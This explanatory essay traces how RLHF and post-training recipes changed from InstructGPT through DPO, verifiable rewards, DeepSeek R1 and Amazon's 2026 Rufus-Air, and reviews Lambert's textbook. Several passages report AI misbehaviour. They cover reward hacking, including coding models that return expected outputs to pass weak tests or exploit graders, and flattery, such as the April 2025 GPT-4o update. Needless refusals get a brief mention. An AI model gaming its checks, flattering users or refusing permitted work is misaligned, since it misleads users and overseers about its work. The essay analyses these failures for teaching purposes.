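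The repeated rounds add an arrow from the third column back to the second. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in all. It gathered new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it was trained on. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most about 300,000 answers for training the reward model (33,207 prompts with up to nine answers each). Meta's labelers compared two answers at a time, so they may have read as many as 2.8 million.

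Rejection sampling changes the third step. The latest model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and developers fine-tune the model on the chosen answers. This is best-of-n sampling followed by SFT. Meta used only this method up to the fourth version of the model, then added PPO. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhymes, so Meta started including the best answers from all earlier rounds.

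Meta also measured where its reward models made mistakes. On Meta's helpfulness data, the helpfulness model agreed with labelers 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% when they saw little difference. Many of its errors were therefore on close calls, where a wrong choice does little harm.

Meta kept the KL penalty partly to reduce reward hacking, which it described as getting high scores from the reward model but low scores from people. Raschka's summary leaves out this explanation, and the rest of his post doesn't warn about the problem.

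### Direct preference optimization: no separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the reward model from the second column and the reinforcement learning from the third. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on comparison data with this loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[P(y_w) / P_ref(y_w)] − β log[P(y_l) / P_ref(y_l)] )

The symbols y_w, y_l, σ and β have their earlier meanings. P is the probability that the policy gives an answer, and P_ref is the reference model's. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in Huyen's post, with β times a log-ratio in place of each score. The derivation takes four steps:

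1. For any set of scores r, one policy earns the highest average reward after the KL penalty. It gives each answer the probability P_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log[P(y) / P_ref(y)] + β log Z.
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels.
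4. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, which contains only the policy and the reference model.

At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the policy later becomes 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the winner and one-twentieth as likely to write the loser, the log-ratios are about 2 and −3. With β set to 0.1, the implied scores are then 0.2 and −0.3, and the loss falls to about 0.47. As with a reward model, the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly have the most effect.

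DPO still uses labelers, comparisons and a reference model. But the policy generates no text during training, so it gets no feedback on mistakes that are missing from the dataset. DPO therefore lacks part of what Goldberg valued in reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters, and it matched or beat PPO on their tasks. Raschka listed it among his alternatives in 2023 and wrote that its practical value remained to be seen. Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used DPO until late that year, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in each update). DPO then dominated open models through 2024. In *Lecture 1* of his course, Lambert gives a practitioner's estimate that DPO achieves "~80% or more" of the final performance, and he adds that the evidence on which method is best is mixed.

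### Verifiable rewards: a program in place of the reward model

In late 2024, Lambert and his colleagues published Tülu 3, an open recipe that introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In RLVR, a program scores answers by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, running tests on code, or checking that a response has the requested format. This program replaces the reward model in the third column of the diagram, and nobody has to collect comparisons for it.

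The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, lists Tülu 3's three stages as SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs and RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The SFT examples came mostly from other language models, such as GPT-4o, which had largely replaced the human labeler in the diagram's first column. Some versions of the pipeline still used PPO. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a related recipe in which models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were trained with PPO on verifiable rewards, with a value function initialized from a reward model.

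DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made RLVR famous in 2025 with its reasoning model R1, for which it rearranged the steps:

1. SFT on more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning.
2. RLVR on reasoning problems until the scores stopped improving.
3. A second round of SFT, on about 800,000 examples selected mainly from the model's own answers.
4. Reinforcement learning with both verifiable rewards and reward models trained on preferences.

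Human preferences still matter in the last stage, but most of the work comes earlier.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the errors of a learned reward model, but developers still have to worry about reward hacking. The check may be exact, but passing it can differ from doing the task well. For example, a coding model can pass a weak set of tests with a program that only returns the expected outputs. Lambert goes too far in his March 2026 talk, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, when he calls verifiable rewards "exact" and says they involve no proxy objective. In *Lecture 9*, he himself describes models that exploit graders and test software instead of solving the task.

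### A recipe from September 2026

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete training recipe from Amazon. The recipe starts with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any given token. Training then has eight stages, in order: SFT, reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding as an agent, web search and RLHF. The six stages between SFT and RLHF all use reinforcement learning.

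SFT is far larger than it was when the diagram was drawn. The team used 9.01 million examples, about 700 times as many as InstructGPT, and trained on them three times. This took 512 GPUs about 13 days and was the most expensive stage for which they give costs. They call SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". Before any reinforcement learning, their model beat the official chat version of the same base model on several tests. The examples came from 17 public datasets, and the team commissioned no new human labels.

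The stages in this pipeline are ordered mainly by how easily a model could exploit each reward. Reasoning and coding come early because programs can check the results. RLHF comes last because preference scores are the easiest to exploit, and running it last limits the time the model spends training against them. Reward-model failure therefore helps determine the order of the whole pipeline, whereas in the posts of 2022 and 2023 it was at most a caution attached to the last step.

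Huyen's readers would recognize the RLHF stage. The model answers 75,815 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, and a reward model trained on comparisons scores the answers. But the team downloaded a ready-made reward model and replaced PPO with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt and so needs no value function. They also reduced the scores of overlong answers to counter the bias towards length that OpenAI had found in 2020.

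Chang and colleagues also report that with one set of varied, complex prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model couldn't score those prompts reliably, so the team switched to simpler ones. In the final run, the model's win rate on a test of hard prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. Another AI model judged both tests, so these gains aren't direct evidence that people prefer the answers. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

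| Recipe | Stages after the base model | What judges the answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO | A reward model trained on labelers' rankings |
| Llama 2, 2023 | SFT, then repeated rounds of reward-model training and tuning | Two reward models |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Preference pairs, then programs |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | SFT, RLVR, SFT again, mixed reinforcement learning | Programs, later joined by reward models |
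| Rufus-Air, 2026 | SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning, RLHF | Mostly programs and AI judges, then a reward model |

Other recent recipes differ in their later stages. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training twelve specialist models and then combining their skills in one through *on-policy distillation*. In this method, the model being trained writes text and a teacher model supplies the probabilities it should have given each token. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a model for personal devices, puts distillation between SFT and a final stage that mixes RLHF with other rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a teaching book from November, draws the pipeline as pretraining, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. It puts preferences before verifiable rewards, the reverse of Amazon's order. Developers agree on starting with SFT, but no new standard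 diagram exists for what follows.

### From blog post to textbook

Lambert's textbook is the most substantial teaching material to succeed the posts. He finished a first full version in April 2025 and published the 312-page print edition with Manning in July 2026. The online edition is free, and so is a course of about 12 hours with slides and YouTube videos.

Lambert says he wrote the book largely because there were "no canonical references for important topics in the RLHF workflow". In the Manning preface, he says he was shocked by how little was public, "even basic definitions for common training algorithms". In Interconnects' *What I've been building*, he calls the book the one he wished he had had when he started.

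In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, Lambert gives rejection sampling and character training, which shapes a model's personality, as examples of topics he couldn't find explained online. Raschka had explained rejection sampling in 2023, but only in a few sentences on Llama 2, so Lambert's complaint was fair for anyone who wanted to implement the method.

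The introduction to Lambert's book still has a section called "RLHF in Three Steps", but the steps have changed. In the 2022 post, the first step was pretraining, with optional SFT. In the book, the first step is to train a model that can follow a user's questions, so Lambert has returned to OpenAI's numbering and now treats SFT as necessary. He cites the 2022 post as one of the sources for what he calls the canonical recipe of that time.

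He then places those steps inside *post-training*, which is all the training that follows the base model. He divides post-training into SFT, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and RLVR. He also concedes in his newsletter that the book's title is "a little outdated".

The book also corrects the Hugging Face post's mistakes about how developers estimate the KL divergence and where the text for InstructGPT's extra training term came from.

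Lambert makes a new slip when he writes that a reward model outputs the probability that a text is "of high quality". In his own formulas, only the difference between two scores gives a probability.

### What the over-optimization chapter adds

The Hugging Face post has one sentence about gibberish, while the book has a chapter on over-optimization and another on regularization, the methods that keep training from changing a model too much.

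The first of these chapters in the RLHF Book includes a sketch of the curve missing from all seven posts, which shows quality falling as the training reward rises. Lambert also covers Goodhart's law and Anthropic's test with a second reward model.

He also describes a form that may not show up in any measurement, in which a model becomes wordy, flattering or rigid. His example is the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which called a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet "incredibly powerful". The answer was fluent, so a reader watching for the gibberish described in the 2022 post would have had no reason to suspect the reward.

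Lambert's remedies are less convincing than his diagnosis. He suggests larger policies, groups of reward models and different training algorithms, but in OpenAI's 2022 experiments a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. He also proposes learning from what users do, such as closing a tab or asking for another answer, though he warns that a more specific reward can make training less stable. The GPT-4o update, for which OpenAI had added users' ratings to the rewards, is another reason for caution about learning from users.

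The regularization chapter partly returns to the older picture. It introduces over-optimization as something that "looks like models that output nonsensical text", with examples such as repeated words and sudden changes of language. A student who started with this chapter could miss the flattery and padding that the previous chapter describes.

In the course, Lambert raises the problem sooner. After showing OpenAI's three-step diagram in the first lecture, he uses a slide to warn of reward hacking, wordiness, flattery and needless refusals.

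### What in the old posts is still correct

Huyen's formula for training a reward model holds up best. Meta used it for Llama 2, with an optional adjustment for how strongly labelers preferred the chosen response, and Amazon's final stage uses a reward model with Bradley–Terry scores. The KL-penalised objective in the Hugging Face and Huyen posts is also still useful. DPO solves the same problem with a different method, and RLHF Book describes the penalty as standard in most RLHF work as of 2026.

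The posts' account of PPO is correct for InstructGPT and the last version of Llama 2's chat model, and much of it applies to RLVR runs that use PPO. It only partly describes GRPO and doesn't describe DPO. *LoongSage* (2026), a paper on training software, reports that when programs check the answers, the main workload shifts from managing reward and reference models to generating answers and running the checks.

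The figures for data and computing power have aged most. Huyen gave 10,000 to 100,000 examples as the typical range for SFT, and Amazon used 9 million. She wrote that pretraining took 98% of InstructGPT's computing power. Lambert estimates that post-training took about 5% of the total for DeepSeek R1, and he says the share is growing. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, another open model, ran for about four weeks on 224 GPUs, and the model's scores were still rising when the team had to stop.

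Lambert notes that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI models rather than from human labelers like those in the diagram. In his March 2026 talk, he said that human preferences "haven't gone away" but are no longer the industry's main focus.

None of this shows exactly how companies train today's most widely used chatbots. RLHF Book says that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that their developers haven't released full details. A writer explaining these models today would have to rely on open recipes, much as writers in 2022 relied on the InstructGPT paper.
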